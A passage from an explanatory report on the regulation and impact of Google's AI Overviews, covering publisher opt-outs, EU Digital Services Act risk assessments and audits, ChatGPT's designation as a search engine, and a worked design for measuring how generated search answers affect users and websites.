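that is, when *p* is above about 4.8%, or one search in 21. So the critics are right about any subject that many websites cover. Hundreds of pages explain why ibuprofen and lisinopril don't mix, and removing one will almost never stop Google from answering. They may be wrong about a newspaper's exclusive investigation or a database that nobody else has. Even then, other sites may summarise an exclusive story within hours, and Google can use those summaries instead.

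If all the good sources on a subject opted out of AI Overviews together, Google might have to withhold the AI answer. But then every site on the subject would regain its visits, including any that had not opted out, so each publisher has a reason to let the others take the risk. Some publishers told the CMA that AI Overviews are so prominent that they may not feel able to opt out. The CMA replied that the opt-out requirement will strengthen their position in negotiations with Google and that it will monitor the results. Google has a reason to pay a publisher to stay only if the answer would be worse without its content, so the requirement should help publishers with unusual content much more than the rest.

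Opting out could also make the answers worse. If careful health publishers opt out and less careful ones stay, Google may still answer medical questions but draw on poorer pages. The links below the answer would be as good as before, but people who read only the answer would be worse off. No regulator has published an estimate of this risk.

Page-by-page control will let publishers test most of this. A publisher with 2,000 similar articles could pick 1,000 at random, opt them out for three months and compare the two halves. That would show whether opted-out pages get more or fewer visits. Repeated searches would show how often the AI Overview disappears and what replaces its sources. The test wouldn't show what happens when many publishers opt out at once.

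### What the regulators measured about users

The CMA expects the requirement to improve web content by strengthening publishers' position, give people clearer sources that they can check, and increase competition among AI services. It didn't measure any of these effects. In its final decision, it calls the benefits "potentially very large" but difficult to state with precision, and none of its evidence shows whether people who saw AI Overviews were better or worse informed.

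An earlier version asked Google to publish measurements of how factual its AI answers are. Google objected that this would reveal sensitive information to competitors, and the authority dropped the idea. It reasoned that the public couldn't compare Google's figures with those of rivals that publish none, and that it had seen no evidence that Google is less factual than comparable services. But such evidence is hard to find while nobody publishes figures, and knowing that other services are equally bad doesn't help someone who gets a wrong answer about a drug. Google still has to explain how it ensures and measures factuality.

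The authority plans to judge whether the requirement works by tracking how many publishers opt out, what happens to their traffic and whether Google makes deals with them. To assess the effect on users, it mentions counting the links in AI answers and possibly using interviews or similar evidence about trust. Both are poor measures of accuracy. Even broken links raised trust in Li and Aral's experiment, so links and trust could both increase without the answers becoming more accurate.

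In December 2025, the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into similar complaints about Google's use of online content for AI. According to CBINEWS, officials were concerned that publishers had no way to keep their content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, and the investigation also covers Google's use of YouTube creators' videos to train AI. The Commission was still gathering information in the summer of 2026, when it issued a questionnaire. An opt-out like the British one might resolve the complaint about choice, but not complaints about payment or lost visits.

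An antitrust case mainly concerns whether a dominant company treats competitors and business partners unfairly. Users matter indirectly, because competition is supposed to protect choice and quality. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on the risks of large platforms and search engines, is better suited to addressing whether AI Overviews mislead people about their health or an election.

### France as a test case

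French publishers complained soon after AI Overviews launched in France on July 22, 2026. Assessing their complaint, like the Wikipedia study, requires estimating how much traffic they would have had without AI Overviews. France is an unusually good place to estimate this because AI Overviews went from absent to appearing at a high rate within weeks, long after they reached neighbouring countries. The launch also came after the May redesign, so a French study would cover a version much closer to the current product than the American studies do.

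One design would use publishers' own records to compare readers in France with French-speaking readers in Belgium and Switzerland. Aral and colleagues' audit did not include Belgium or Switzerland among the countries without AI Overviews, but it used only English queries, so researchers would first have to check that AI Overviews were already appearing for French queries there. If so, exposure changed only in France, and researchers could compare visits to the same article from both groups. Suppose an article's monthly visits from Google fell from 10,000 to 8,000 in France and from 1,000 to 950 in Belgium. French visits would be at 80% of their old level and Belgian visits at 95%, so the estimated effect would be 0.80 / 0.95 − 1, a fall of about 16%.

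The date complicates the comparison, because the football World Cup had ended three days earlier and much of France goes on holiday in August. Belgians and Swiss also watch football and take holidays, but not necessarily in the same weeks or to the same extent. Researchers should therefore leave out sport, compare each week with the same week in earlier years, and give most weight to the months from September onwards. They should also check when AI Mode became available in each country, or they might attribute its effect to AI Overviews.

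A second test uses Wikipedia and needs no cooperation from publishers. In the October revision, English gained AI Overviews and French was one of the languages without them. French gained them in July 2026, when Germany had already had them for more than a year. If AI Overviews caused the earlier fall, search visits to French articles should now drop relative to German ones. A new chatbot popular with English speakers couldn't explain that drop. It could be small, because French Wikipedia also has many readers in Africa, Canada and Belgium.

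Visits are the easiest outcome to study in this way because websites record them automatically. Effects on what people know or decide are harder to study, since nobody can now survey the French public as it was before July 22. Researchers would need data that organisations were already collecting in the same form on both sides of the border, such as calls to poison centres about mixing medicines, or regular surveys that test knowledge of health or politics. Without such records, researchers can learn from the French launch how many readers publishers lost, but not whether those readers ended up worse informed.

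## The EU's risk assessment of AI Overviews

The EU's Digital Services Act requires Google to assess whether its search engine could harm public health, elections or media diversity, and to publish the results. Google's assessments of AI Overviews are therefore an example of what a company produces when an impact assessment is legally required. The published assessments cover only the first few months after the European launch in March 2025, well before the redesign of May 2026.

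### What the Act requires

The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Google counted more than 364 million signed-in accounts using Search in an average month, eight times the threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these services and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

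Each company has to look for "systemic risks". The Act doesn't define the term but lists four groups of harm that an assessment must cover. The examples in the last column of the table don't come from the Act.

| Group | What it covers | How an AI Overview could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Its spread through the service | An answer defames a business |
| Fundamental rights | Free expression and information, media pluralism, privacy, consumer protection and children's rights, among others | News sites lose the visits that pay for their reporting |
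| Civic life | Public debate, elections and public security | An answer names the wrong head of government |
| Health and well-being | Public health, minors, gender-based violence, and serious physical or mental harm | An answer gives a normal range for a liver test without saying whom it applies to |

The duty covers how people use a service as well as how it is designed, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). The Board brings together the national regulators that enforce the Act. Its yearly reports cover risks that recur across many services and good ways to reduce them, so they complement each company's own assessment.

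Companies must repeat their assessment every year. They must also do one before releasing any feature that is likely to have a critical impact on the risks, though the Act doesn't say how large an impact counts as critical. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find, and consider how those measures affect rights such as free expression. Each year, an outside auditor paid by the company checks whether the company has complied.

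The company publishes its risk assessment and the audit within three months of receiving the auditor's report. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but the Commission and the regulator in its home country (Ireland, in Google's case) receive the full text. The company must also keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the Commission on request.

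Researchers approved by a regulator can request a company's internal data to study systemic risks or check whether its measures are adequate. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that others, including researchers at nonprofit organisations, have a right to data already publicly accessible on the service.

### The assessment Google filed before the launch

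The Commission asked about generative AI in search a year before AI Overviews reached Europe. It gave Google Search, Bing and six large platforms until April 5, 2024 to explain how they dealt with the risks generative AI posed to elections, according to Out-Law News' *Gen-AI risk management under Digital Services Act scrutiny*.

Google filed an extra assessment of AI Overviews before launching them in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed this in a written answer to the European Parliament in August 2025 (Ferrari, 2025, *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA*). The filing suggests that Google thought AI Overviews might have a critical impact, although it may have filed only as a precaution.

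Virkkunen said the Commission was reviewing the assessment as part of its regular checks on Google. The review was apparently still going on in December 2025, when EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, reported that the Commission was assessing Google's use of AI summaries. Google had already extended AI Overviews to every member state except France by October. The Act allows this because it requires a company to assess a risky feature before launch but not to wait for approval. Italy's regulator has since referred AI Overviews to the Commission under a procedure for suspected systemic infringements.

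### What the yearly reports contain

Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2024* (2025) covers July 2023 to June 2024. AI Overviews launched in the United States about six weeks before that period ended, but not in the EU, and the report has no section on them. In its summary of findings, Google describes generative AI as a technology with great benefits that could also make it easier for others to produce scams, false information and child abuse images.

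The next report, Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025), covers the period up to June 2025, including the first three months of AI Overviews in the EU. Google published it in December 2025, about nine months after the launch. The section on AI Overviews is less than one page long, in a document of more than 150 pages.

That page lists Google's safeguards. AI Overviews use the same ranking systems as ordinary results and must be supported by high-quality web pages. Before generating an answer, Google's software checks whether the user seems to be looking for hate speech, sexual or violent material, or information about private individuals. The answers must also follow stricter rules than ordinary links, including rules on content that contradicts the consensus on matters of public interest. Users can report bad answers. Before launching in any country, Google has people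 rate the results and compare versions side by side, and testers try to provoke harmful answers. Google adds that it designed some of these safeguards after lessons from the American launch.

These are sensible measures, but Google gives no figures for how well any of them works. Its only statement about accuracy is that hallucinations are "very rare" because AI Overviews stick closely to their source pages, and it cites no measurement to support this. It also doesn't define a hallucination. If the word covers any claim that the cited pages don't support, Xu and colleagues' figure of 11.0% contradicts Google's statement. Google may be right if it means only claims with no basis anywhere.

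Elsewhere in the same report, Google does measure the effects of its safeguards.

| Safeguard | Result that Google reports |
|---|---|
| Warnings on searches for child abuse material | 15% fewer follow-up searches for such material |
| Easier removal and lower ranking of explicit images | Exposure in search results down by more than 70% |
| Automated removals affecting EU users | Fewer than 0.01% reversed after an objection |
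| Safeguards for AI Overviews | No figures |

The first row is the most relevant to AI Overviews. Google must have arrived at the 15% by comparing what people did after seeing a warning with what they did without one. It could make a similar comparison for AI Overviews, for example by measuring how often people go on to open a health website with and without an overview. However, more visits to health websites wouldn't be as clearly good as fewer searches for abuse material.

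Google does not appear to have published a 2026 report yet. If Google keeps the same reporting year, that report will be the first to cover the May 2026 redesign. The French launch in July 2026 will fall into the following report, which would come out in late 2027 on the current schedule.

### Which risks Google names

Google divides the four groups of harm into 42 "risk statements" and assessed 39 of them for Search. Several could apply to AI Overviews, including the risks that the service contains content promoting unhealthy practices, deceptive information about elections, or misleading information about a business. Two others concern media pluralism and whether people can make informed decisions about what they view.

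None of the 42 risks on Google's list refers specifically to false statements that the service writes itself. An AI Overview with a false claim about a medicine could still count as harmful content that is "available on a service". But Google says the list is substantially the same as in 2024, when AI Overviews hadn't reached the EU, and its explanations of the risks mostly fit a search engine that links to other people's pages.

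For example, Google found elevated remaining risk for some of the statements about public health. It explains that it keeps harmful pages in its results for people who express an intent to find them, and that removing too much would restrict access to information. It gives a similar reason for the remaining risk of fraudulent information about businesses. But these reasons don't address bad answers to ordinary questions. Alex Rivlin, the traveller who called a scammer's number from an AI Overview, was looking for a cruise line's customer service. Others received bad answers when they looked up the normal range for a liver test.

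Google acknowledges that people may find features such as featured snippets more credible because of how it presents them, and says it therefore applies stricter policies to them. The same concern applies at least as strongly to AI Overviews, since in Li and Aral's experiment even broken links raised readers' trust. The page on AI Overviews doesn't cover whether readers trust them too much.

Google concludes that the remaining risk to media pluralism is low. It relies on studies that predate AI Overviews. *The Economist* found no ideological bias in Google's news results in 2019. Stanford researchers collected 4 million links from searches for candidates in the 2018 American elections and found that Google excluded neither left-wing nor right-wing sources. A Hamburg study from 2022 compared the top ten results for 3,537 queries and found more distinct websites on Google than on three competitors.

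These studies are reasonable evidence that Google's links come from a variety of sources. But they don't address the complaint that AI Overviews lead fewer people to follow those links, which Agarwal and Sen's experiment confirmed. The links below an AI Overview could stay equally diverse even if every site listed lost visits.

### A comparison with the wrong alternative

Google estimates each risk as it would be without any precautions (the "inherent" risk) and with its precautions in place (the "residual" risk). Comparing the two shows how much the precautions help, but not whether AI Overviews make Search safer or more dangerous. That would require comparing Search with and without AI Overviews, which the 2025 report doesn't do on the page about AI Overviews or in its findings on media pluralism.

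The two comparisons can give opposite results. The numbers in the invented example below are counts of serious mistakes that people make after a million health searches.

| Version of Search | Serious mistakes per million searches |
|---|---|
| Ordinary results only | 100 |
| With AI Overviews and no safeguards | 1,000 |
| With AI Overviews and safeguards | 200 |

Under Google's method, the safeguards would count as an 80% reduction, from 1,000 mistakes to 200. But the launch would have doubled the number of mistakes, from 100 to 200. If the safeguards had brought the number down to 50, the launch would have halved it. Knowing only that the safeguards worked well is therefore not enough to tell whether the launch increased or reduced mistakes.

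The scoring makes such changes even harder to see. Google scores a risk's severity by how many people it could affect and whether the harm is reversible, then combines severity with probability. It gives severity more weight, so a rare but grave harm ranks above a common but minor one. This works well for setting priorities but less well for detecting what a new feature has changed, because a feature often changes a harm's probability rather than its severity.

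Google doesn't give the weights. Suppose severity counts for 70% of the score and probability for 30%, both on a scale from 1 to 5. A harm with severity 5 and probability 2 scores 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1. If a new feature makes the harm much more frequent and its probability rises to 3, the score becomes 4.4. Both scores round to 4, so the assessment shows no change.

### What the auditor found

The accounting firm EY audited Google's compliance with the DSA for the year to May 31, 2025, which includes the European launch of AI Overviews. The *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) sets out EY's findings and Google's replies. EY checked 352 obligations across Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, and found that Google had complied with 331 of them in all material respects.

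EY nevertheless gave all five services, including Search, a negative overall opinion. The Commission's audit rules require this if a service fails even one obligation. Google objects that the rule gives a misleading picture. The objection is reasonable, since one of the failures was that Google Maps hadn't published some of its terms in all 24 official languages. Readers can therefore learn very little about AI Overviews from the overall opinion.

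EY rated Search "positive with comments" on risk assessment and mitigation, meaning that Google complied but could improve. It recommended that Google document the reasons for its scores well enough for an auditor to reproduce those scores, which suggests that EY had found this difficult with the existing documents.

EY also wanted changes to the form Google uses for assessments outside the yearly cycle, such as the one for AI Overviews. It wanted Google to state on the form whether a new feature had changed the service's overall risk or Google's preparedness for it, and to add a section on how factors such as algorithms and deliberate manipulation affect the risks. If Google used the old form for AI Overviews, it may never have stated in its assessment whether they made Search riskier overall.

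Google agreed to change the form, and EY's deadline was February 28, 2026, nearly three months before the redesign that joined AI Overviews to AI Mode. Google had to assess the redesign in advance if it thought a critical impact was likely, and the new form should have made any such assessment more informative.

These findings concern whether Google followed the required process, so EY could have approved every step even if many of the answers were wrong.

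### AlgorithmWatch's complaint and data request

In autumn 2025, AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems, joined other NGOs, associations and media organisations in a complaint to Germany's Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Act. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, AlgorithmWatch argues that AI Overviews take visits away from the organisations that produce reliable information, and that the answers users get instead are unreliable.

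AlgorithmWatch's main example comes from searches about the German government in September 2025. Several AI Overviews named Olaf Scholz as chancellor, although Friedrich Merz had replaced him in May. AlgorithmWatch says Google had claimed not to show AI Overviews for news or politics. When AlgorithmWatch searched again after the complaint, AI Overviews on political subjects had become less common. It suspects the complaint may have caused the change, but acknowledges there could be another reason.

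The mistake about Scholz is good evidence that Google's safeguards could fail on a simple and important fact, but a few searches can't show how often they failed. AlgorithmWatch also wrote that it was unclear whether Google had assessed the risks before launch. This claim is weaker, because the Commission had confirmed in August that Google filed an assessment. AlgorithmWatch's stronger objection is that outsiders can't judge whether the assessment was any good.

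New rules on researchers' access to internal data took effect in late October 2025, and AlgorithmWatch submitted a request that week to obtain the missing evidence. It asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the AI Overview. The German regulator first checks whether such a request meets the requirements, and the Irish regulator makes the final decision because Google's European company is in Ireland. Google can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would expose trade secrets or security weaknesses.

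It is unclear whether AlgorithmWatch got the access it requested. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September 2026 that it was already using this access for an investigation, but the press release they link to only announces the request. No decision or results appear to be public.

Even a full answer might not show how much traffic AI Overviews take from websites, because many people who stay on Google would have stayed without them. AlgorithmWatch would learn much more from weekly figures for each country, because AI Overviews reached EU countries at different times between March 2025 and July 2026.

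Publishers have also turned to competition law. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that five French publisher groups have added evidence from the July 2026 launch to the Commission's separate antitrust investigation.

### Arguments for confidentiality and for judgment

Google has good reasons to keep some of its assessment secret. If it described which wordings get past its filters, scammers who plant false phone numbers could use that information. Google says it may remove details of vulnerabilities and security measures from the public version for this reason. Google's staff may also write more frankly about weaknesses if competitors and people suing the company can't read the whole assessment. The Commission still receives the full text.

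This justifies withholding methods much more than withholding results. A scammer would gain nothing from knowing what share of health answers contained a serious error. The page on AI Overviews has no marked redactions, so readers can't tell whether Google removed figures or never included any. In Britain, Google objected that publishing accuracy figures would help its competitors. That objection is weaker in the EU, where Bing has the same duties and the Commission could ask both companies for the same figures.

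A better case for relying on judgment instead of numbers is that media pluralism has no agreed unit of measurement, and that a company has to assess a new feature before people have used it. Counting the websites in a list of results, for example, is a poor measure of pluralism because it doesn't show whether a local newspaper can survive.

Very rare harms are also hard to measure by testing. If testers check 1,000 answers and find none that could kill someone, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked, so to show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would have to check about 3 million answers without finding a dangerous one. With hundreds of millions of users, even a rate far below 3 in 1,000 could mean many dangerous answers. No team of doctors could check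 3 million answers, so experts have to reason about how a dangerous answer might arise and what would stop it.

But these arguments apply less to AI Overviews than to an entirely new product. By March 2025, Google had already run AI Overviews in the United States for ten months. It had records of which searches triggered them, what people clicked and which answers users reported. An assessment could have used those figures and still left the final weighing to judgment. Publishing the figures would also let outsiders see where they disagree with Google, such as on how many errors there are or how many are acceptable.

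### Whether ChatGPT has the same duties

The Act describes a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and that returns results in any format. Google Search clearly fit this description before it had generated answers, so AI Overviews came under the Act as a feature of it. ChatGPT's status was less clear because it can search the web but can also answer from what its model learned in training.

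In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, well over the threshold. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the Commission should look at what the service does for its users, and that a service can be a search engine even if it combines its findings into an answer instead of returning a list of links. The words "any format" support that reading.

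The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, by which time its search feature had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties this brings, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Those duties therefore did not yet apply to ChatGPT in early December 2026.

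Commentators still disagree about how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that they apply to its information retrieval but not to its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine say the decision doesn't appear to separate the two. They also point out that a company must assess "related systems" as well as the service itself, and they think the chat function could be such a system.

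The difference matters for someone who asks ChatGPT about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril. If ChatGPT searches the web first, OpenAI clearly has to consider the risk of a false answer. If it answers from training alone, OpenAI might not have to on the narrower reading, even though the question is the same and the user might not notice whether ChatGPT searched. The narrower reading would also leave out the answers that give users no sources to check. Covering both kinds of answer would make more sense for protecting health, but the Commission will probably have to settle the point as it supervises the service.

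Stan adds that classifying ChatGPT as a platform would have given OpenAI protection from liability. Under the Act, a company that hosts other people's posts generally isn't liable for illegal ones it doesn't know about. That protection is poorly suited to text written by a company's own model. The regional court in Munich treated an AI Overview as Google's own statement, and a court could reason the same way about ChatGPT, however the Commission classifies it.

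### Britain's narrower duty

Britain's Online Safety Act (2023) also requires search engines to assess risks, and the regulator, Ofcom, treats a generative AI tool as a search service if it searches more than one website or database. A company must assess the impact of any significant change to a service's design or operation before making it. Such an assessment comes closer to comparing search with and without a new feature than Google's yearly reports to the EU do.

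However, the British duty covers fewer kinds of harm. It mainly concerns illegal content and content harmful to children, such as material that encourages suicide or eating disorders. It does not cover publishers' loss of visits or most false medical information shown to adults. For example, a wrong range for a liver test is dangerous but not normally illegal. The EU's public health category is broad enough to include such information.

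## A worked design for an impact assessment

Google's 2025 report to the EU lists the safeguards on AI Overviews but doesn't compare Search with and without AI Overviews. An assessment could make that comparison, and most of the methods it needs already exist.

The design below is for an invented search engine with 50 million users in one country. The company plans to put generated answers on its results page and let people ask follow-up questions, much as Google has done since May 2026. It divides the country into 60 areas and launches in 30 of them, picked at random. The other 30 get the answers six months later. In every area, a random 5% of users go without the answers for a year after the local launch, which makes a holdback group of 2.5 million people. Because the second launch comes six months after the first, the assessment takes 18 months.

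| Link in the chain | Measure | Comparison | Who holds the data | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Share of searches and people that get an answer; share of views that go to a seriously wrong one | Ordinary results for the same searches | The company, with outside experts judging samples | An answer on the screen may go unread |
| Attention and clicks | Organic clicks, time spent per question, return visits | Holdback group | The company | A shorter search can mean a quick answer or a missed warning |
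| Belief | Correct answers in tests, at once and weeks later, with separate results for people with low literacy or another first language | Holdback group | Independent researchers | People may search more carefully in a test than at home |
| Decision | Correct choices in tests; what people say they did after real searches | Holdback group | Independent researchers | People forget, or report what sounds sensible |
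| Outcome in life | Hospital admissions after mixing medicines, money lost to fraud, missed voting deadlines | Holdback group, and areas that launch later | Hospitals, banks and public agencies | The events are rare, and records often omit the cause |
| Later effects on the supply of information | Visits, income, and the number and accuracy of new pages | Areas that launch later | Website owners | Six months may be too short for a website to cut back |

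Most of these measures can show benefits as well as harms. Someone who reads slowly may learn something from a short answer that they would never have found in a long article, and fewer people might take medicines that are dangerous together. Counting only harms would always favour withholding the answers.

### The holdback group

In a similar test, Google removed news publishers from the results of 1% of users in eight EU countries for 78 days and compared them with another 1% who saw the usual results (Liu, 2025, *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content*). The number of daily web search users fell by 0.77% (95% confidence interval 0.58% to 0.97%). A company with this many users can therefore measure changes of less than 1%.

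Before the test, Google gave both groups the same pages for four and a half months to check that the groups behaved alike. It also decided to end the test once its main measures had levelled off. The invented company should copy the check but not the stopping rule, because ad revenue and daily visits can level off long before people's knowledge or health stops changing.

Google counted anyone who logged out or reset their browser as a new person. Over a year, this would move many people between groups, making the groups more alike and the effect look smaller. The main comparison should use signed-in accounts, with separate figures for everyone else.

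Clicks are easy to count, but they don't always show whether a search succeeded. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges watched recordings of searches and decided whether people had found what they needed. They judged that 53.2% of the searches without a click succeeded and 6.5% of those with a click failed. The sample deliberately included many difficult sessions, so neither figure applies to searches in general.

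Hwang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, then built a model that predicts these judgments from scrolling, time on the page and reworded searches. For searches without a click, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successful searches and its accuracy on unsuccessful ones) was 0.68, compared with 0.50 for guessing. If the model correctly classifies 68% of each kind, and generated answers raise the true success rate from 50% to 60%, the measured rate rises only from 50% to 53.6% (0.68 × 60% + 0.32 × 40%).

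A model like this also can't distinguish someone who believes a false answer and stops searching from someone who does the same with a true answer. Satisfaction ratings have the same weakness. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, collected ratings of AI overviews for 6,589 searches on a commercial search engine. Automated scores of how faithful the overviews were to their sources barely correlated with the ratings (less than 0.1). The best model, which also used people's behaviour, reached about 0.46. A long visit to a linked page was ambiguous, because the overview might have failed to answer the question or made the person curious to read more.

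Return visits are more informative than the number of searches. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Bing deliberately made its results worse. People refined their searches more to finish the same task, but gradually came back less often. A rise in queries, which Google cites in favour of its AI features, can therefore be a sign of worse results. But people may also keep returning to a poor search engine. Press Gazette quotes Höppner, a critic of Google's news test, as arguing that ten weeks is too short to expect people to leave a near-monopoly, especially when they don't know what they are missing.

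The invented company could also measure how much its search engine is worth to users. Facebook has kept a random group of users almost free of ads since 2013, and the group made up 0.5% of all users in 2022. That year, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024, *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*) asked 53,166 people with and without ads whether they would leave Facebook for a month in exchange for a sum of money, and a few of the offers were real. People with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, but the median price they wanted was $31.04, almost the same as the $31.95 wanted by people without ads. The company could make similar offers to users with and without generated answers, asking them to give up its search engine for a month. The difference between the two groups' prices would show how much people value the generated answers.

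### Habits that take months to form

Companies' tests typically last between three days and three months, according to the 26 experts at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe. The experts agreed that effects rarely change from positive to negative over time, but named content quality as an exception. When Facebook weakened some quality rules in its ranking for a random group, those people were more active after a month and less active after two years. The experts were thinking mainly of business results such as daily visits, so their view is weak evidence about how long a false belief lasts.

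Google's advertising researchers found a way to separate users' habits from the immediate effect of a page. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe the method in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. They showed two groups different ads, usually for about three months, and then showed both groups the same page. Any remaining difference had to come from what people had learned. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the paper behind that article, reports that people's willingness to click on ads depended on the quality of the ads they had seen before. Google later cut the number of ads on phones by about half over two years, partly because of such studies.

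The same method could show whether generated answers get people out of the habit of opening links. Suppose people with answers make 0.40 organic clicks per search and the holdback group makes 0.60. At the end of the year, a random sample of both groups gets ordinary results for four weeks. If the people who used to have answers now make 0.55 clicks per search, about 0.05 of the original 0.20 gap is due to habit and the other 0.15 to the page. During those weeks, researchers could also test whether these people have become worse at spotting a bad source.

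Google sometimes took measurements before an experiment ended, by giving random users the new version for one day at a time and comparing them with people who had used it for months. If the invented company did this with 1% of its holdback group each day, it could track habits as they formed. Each person in the group would see generated answers on only three or four days a year, though some might react to the novelty on those days.

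### Task tests and follow-up surveys

To find out whether people end up better informed, independent researchers would give members of both groups questions with known answers and let them use the search engine as they normally see it. The questions should come from a random sample of real searches. In the experiment on choosing cars, the researchers made one question in five difficult, and that choice largely determined which tool did better.

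If each person answers one question, the study needs about 4,100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 63% correct at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers would also time the tasks and publish the times beside the accuracy figures, because reaching a wrong answer quickly isn't a benefit.

Four weeks later, the same people would answer again without searching. *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind, in which each of four groups used ChatGPT, Google, an electronic textbook or none of these. On the first of three tasks, the ChatGPT group's scores dropped noticeably from the first test to the later one, while the textbook group's scores were more stable. But on the second task, the ChatGPT group had the highest average in the later test (64.5, compared with 63.1 for Google). With only one task, assessors could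 have concluded either that people forget what they learn from a chatbot or that they remember it well, depending on the task.

Surveys would also ask what people did after searching about health, money or voting, such as whether they called a pharmacist, changed a dose or paid a company they had never dealt with. The researchers should choose whom to survey before anyone searches. If they chose people who had just made a health search, the two groups might no longer be comparable, because generated answers could change who makes such searches. They should also publish each group's response rate, because uneven dropout could distort the comparison.

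### Expert review of the answers people saw

Doctors and other experts would judge a sample of the answers that people received in real searches. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, measures the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. For generated answers, the equivalent is

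Σ(*v*ᵢ × *e*ᵢ) / Σ*v*ᵢ,

where *v*ᵢ is how many times people saw answer *i*, and *e*ᵢ is 1 if the answer contains a serious error and 0 if it doesn't. An error that a million people see then counts a million times as much as an error that one person sees.

A random sample would contain few dangerous answers. Pinterest therefore samples more of the content that a model rates as risky and corrects for this in the calculation. In an invented example, a model marks 10,000 of a million answer views as risky. Doctors check 1,000 of these and find serious errors in 100. They also check 1,000 of the unmarked views and find serious errors in 2. The estimate is 10% of 10,000 plus 0.2% of 990,000, or 2,980 views in a million (0.3%). Without the correction, the rate would appear to be 5.1%. Two-thirds of the estimate depends on the 2 errors found among the unmarked views. By chance alone, the true number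 of errors among those views could be anywhere from about 240 to 7,150, so the doctors should check many more of them.

Reviewers' mistakes matter most when real errors are rare. Dobi and colleagues point out that if one view in 1,000 is harmful, and reviewers wrongly flag one harmless view in 1,000, about half of the views they flag will be harmless. A second expert should check every answer that the first considers dangerous. A button for reporting bad answers can't replace this work. At Pinterest, the measured rates correlated only weakly with confirmed reports from users.

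The review can take severity into account by replacing *e*ᵢ with points, such as 1 for wasted time, 10 for lost money and 100 for a danger to life. Choosing these weights is a moral judgment, so the company should also publish the number of errors at each level to let others apply their own. The experts would rate the top ordinary results for the same searches by the same rules, because a wrong answer does less additional harm if the links below it contain the same mistake.

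### Minors and other vulnerable groups

About 6% of the invented engine's users are minors, so the holdback group includes 150,000 of them. That is enough to detect a rise in a rare harm from 1.0 to about 1.8 per 10,000, but not a rise to 1.2. For minors, the assessment therefore has to rely more on task tests, with extra participants, and on expert review, with extra answers to questions that teenagers ask.

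Past incidents can help researchers decide what to test. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 reported AI incidents in which a child plausibly came to harm or could have. The categories include self-harm, sexual harm, manipulation and misinformation. Like other incident reports, these can't show how often such harm occurs, and the child's age is often unclear. Age can also be unclear in search engine data, because some children use a parent's account or give a false age.

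Researchers could read the questions aloud to people with low literacy and accept spoken answers. People who speak another language at home should be able to search in it. Their comparison group should have ordinary results and a translation tool, since that is what they would use without generated answers. A generated answer in their own language could help them a lot, but they may be less able to check it if the linked pages are in the country's main language.

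The European Board for Digital Services quotes guidance in the Digital Services Act that companies should test their assumptions with the groups most affected. Patients' organisations and literacy teachers could say which mistakes these groups would find hardest to notice. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) warns that comparing many groups easily produces false findings, so the researchers should then name the groups in the plan before they see any data.

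### A regional rollout for effects on websites

Comparing a holdback group with other users can't reveal effects that reach both groups, such as a website publishing less after it loses visitors. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes a similar problem with job listings at Facebook, which wanted to know whether a change would bring applications to jobs that had none. Assigning individual users at random overstated the effect, because both groups were applying for the same jobs. When Facebook assigned whole commuting zones instead, it could measure the effect on employers directly for the first time.

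In the invented launch, researchers would compare local newspapers, clinics and shops in the 30 early areas with those in the 30 later ones. This comparison is less accurate when people cross between areas. *Randomized Experimental Design via Geographic Clustering* (2016) presents a way to draw areas from travel data so that fewer people cross the borders. Readers who live elsewhere also make the comparison less accurate. Suppose 80% of a newspaper's readers live in its area and the rest are spread evenly across the country. If generated answers cut its search visits by 16% among people who have access to them, visits fall by 14.4% in an early area and 1.6% in a later one. The comparison would then show a fall of about 13% instead of 16%.

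Having millions of users doesn't make up for having few areas, a weakness that *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) also notes. If changes in visits normally vary between areas with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the smallest effect that the test would reliably detect is

2.8 × 10 × √(2/30) = 7.2 points.

With only four areas on each side, it would be about 20 points.

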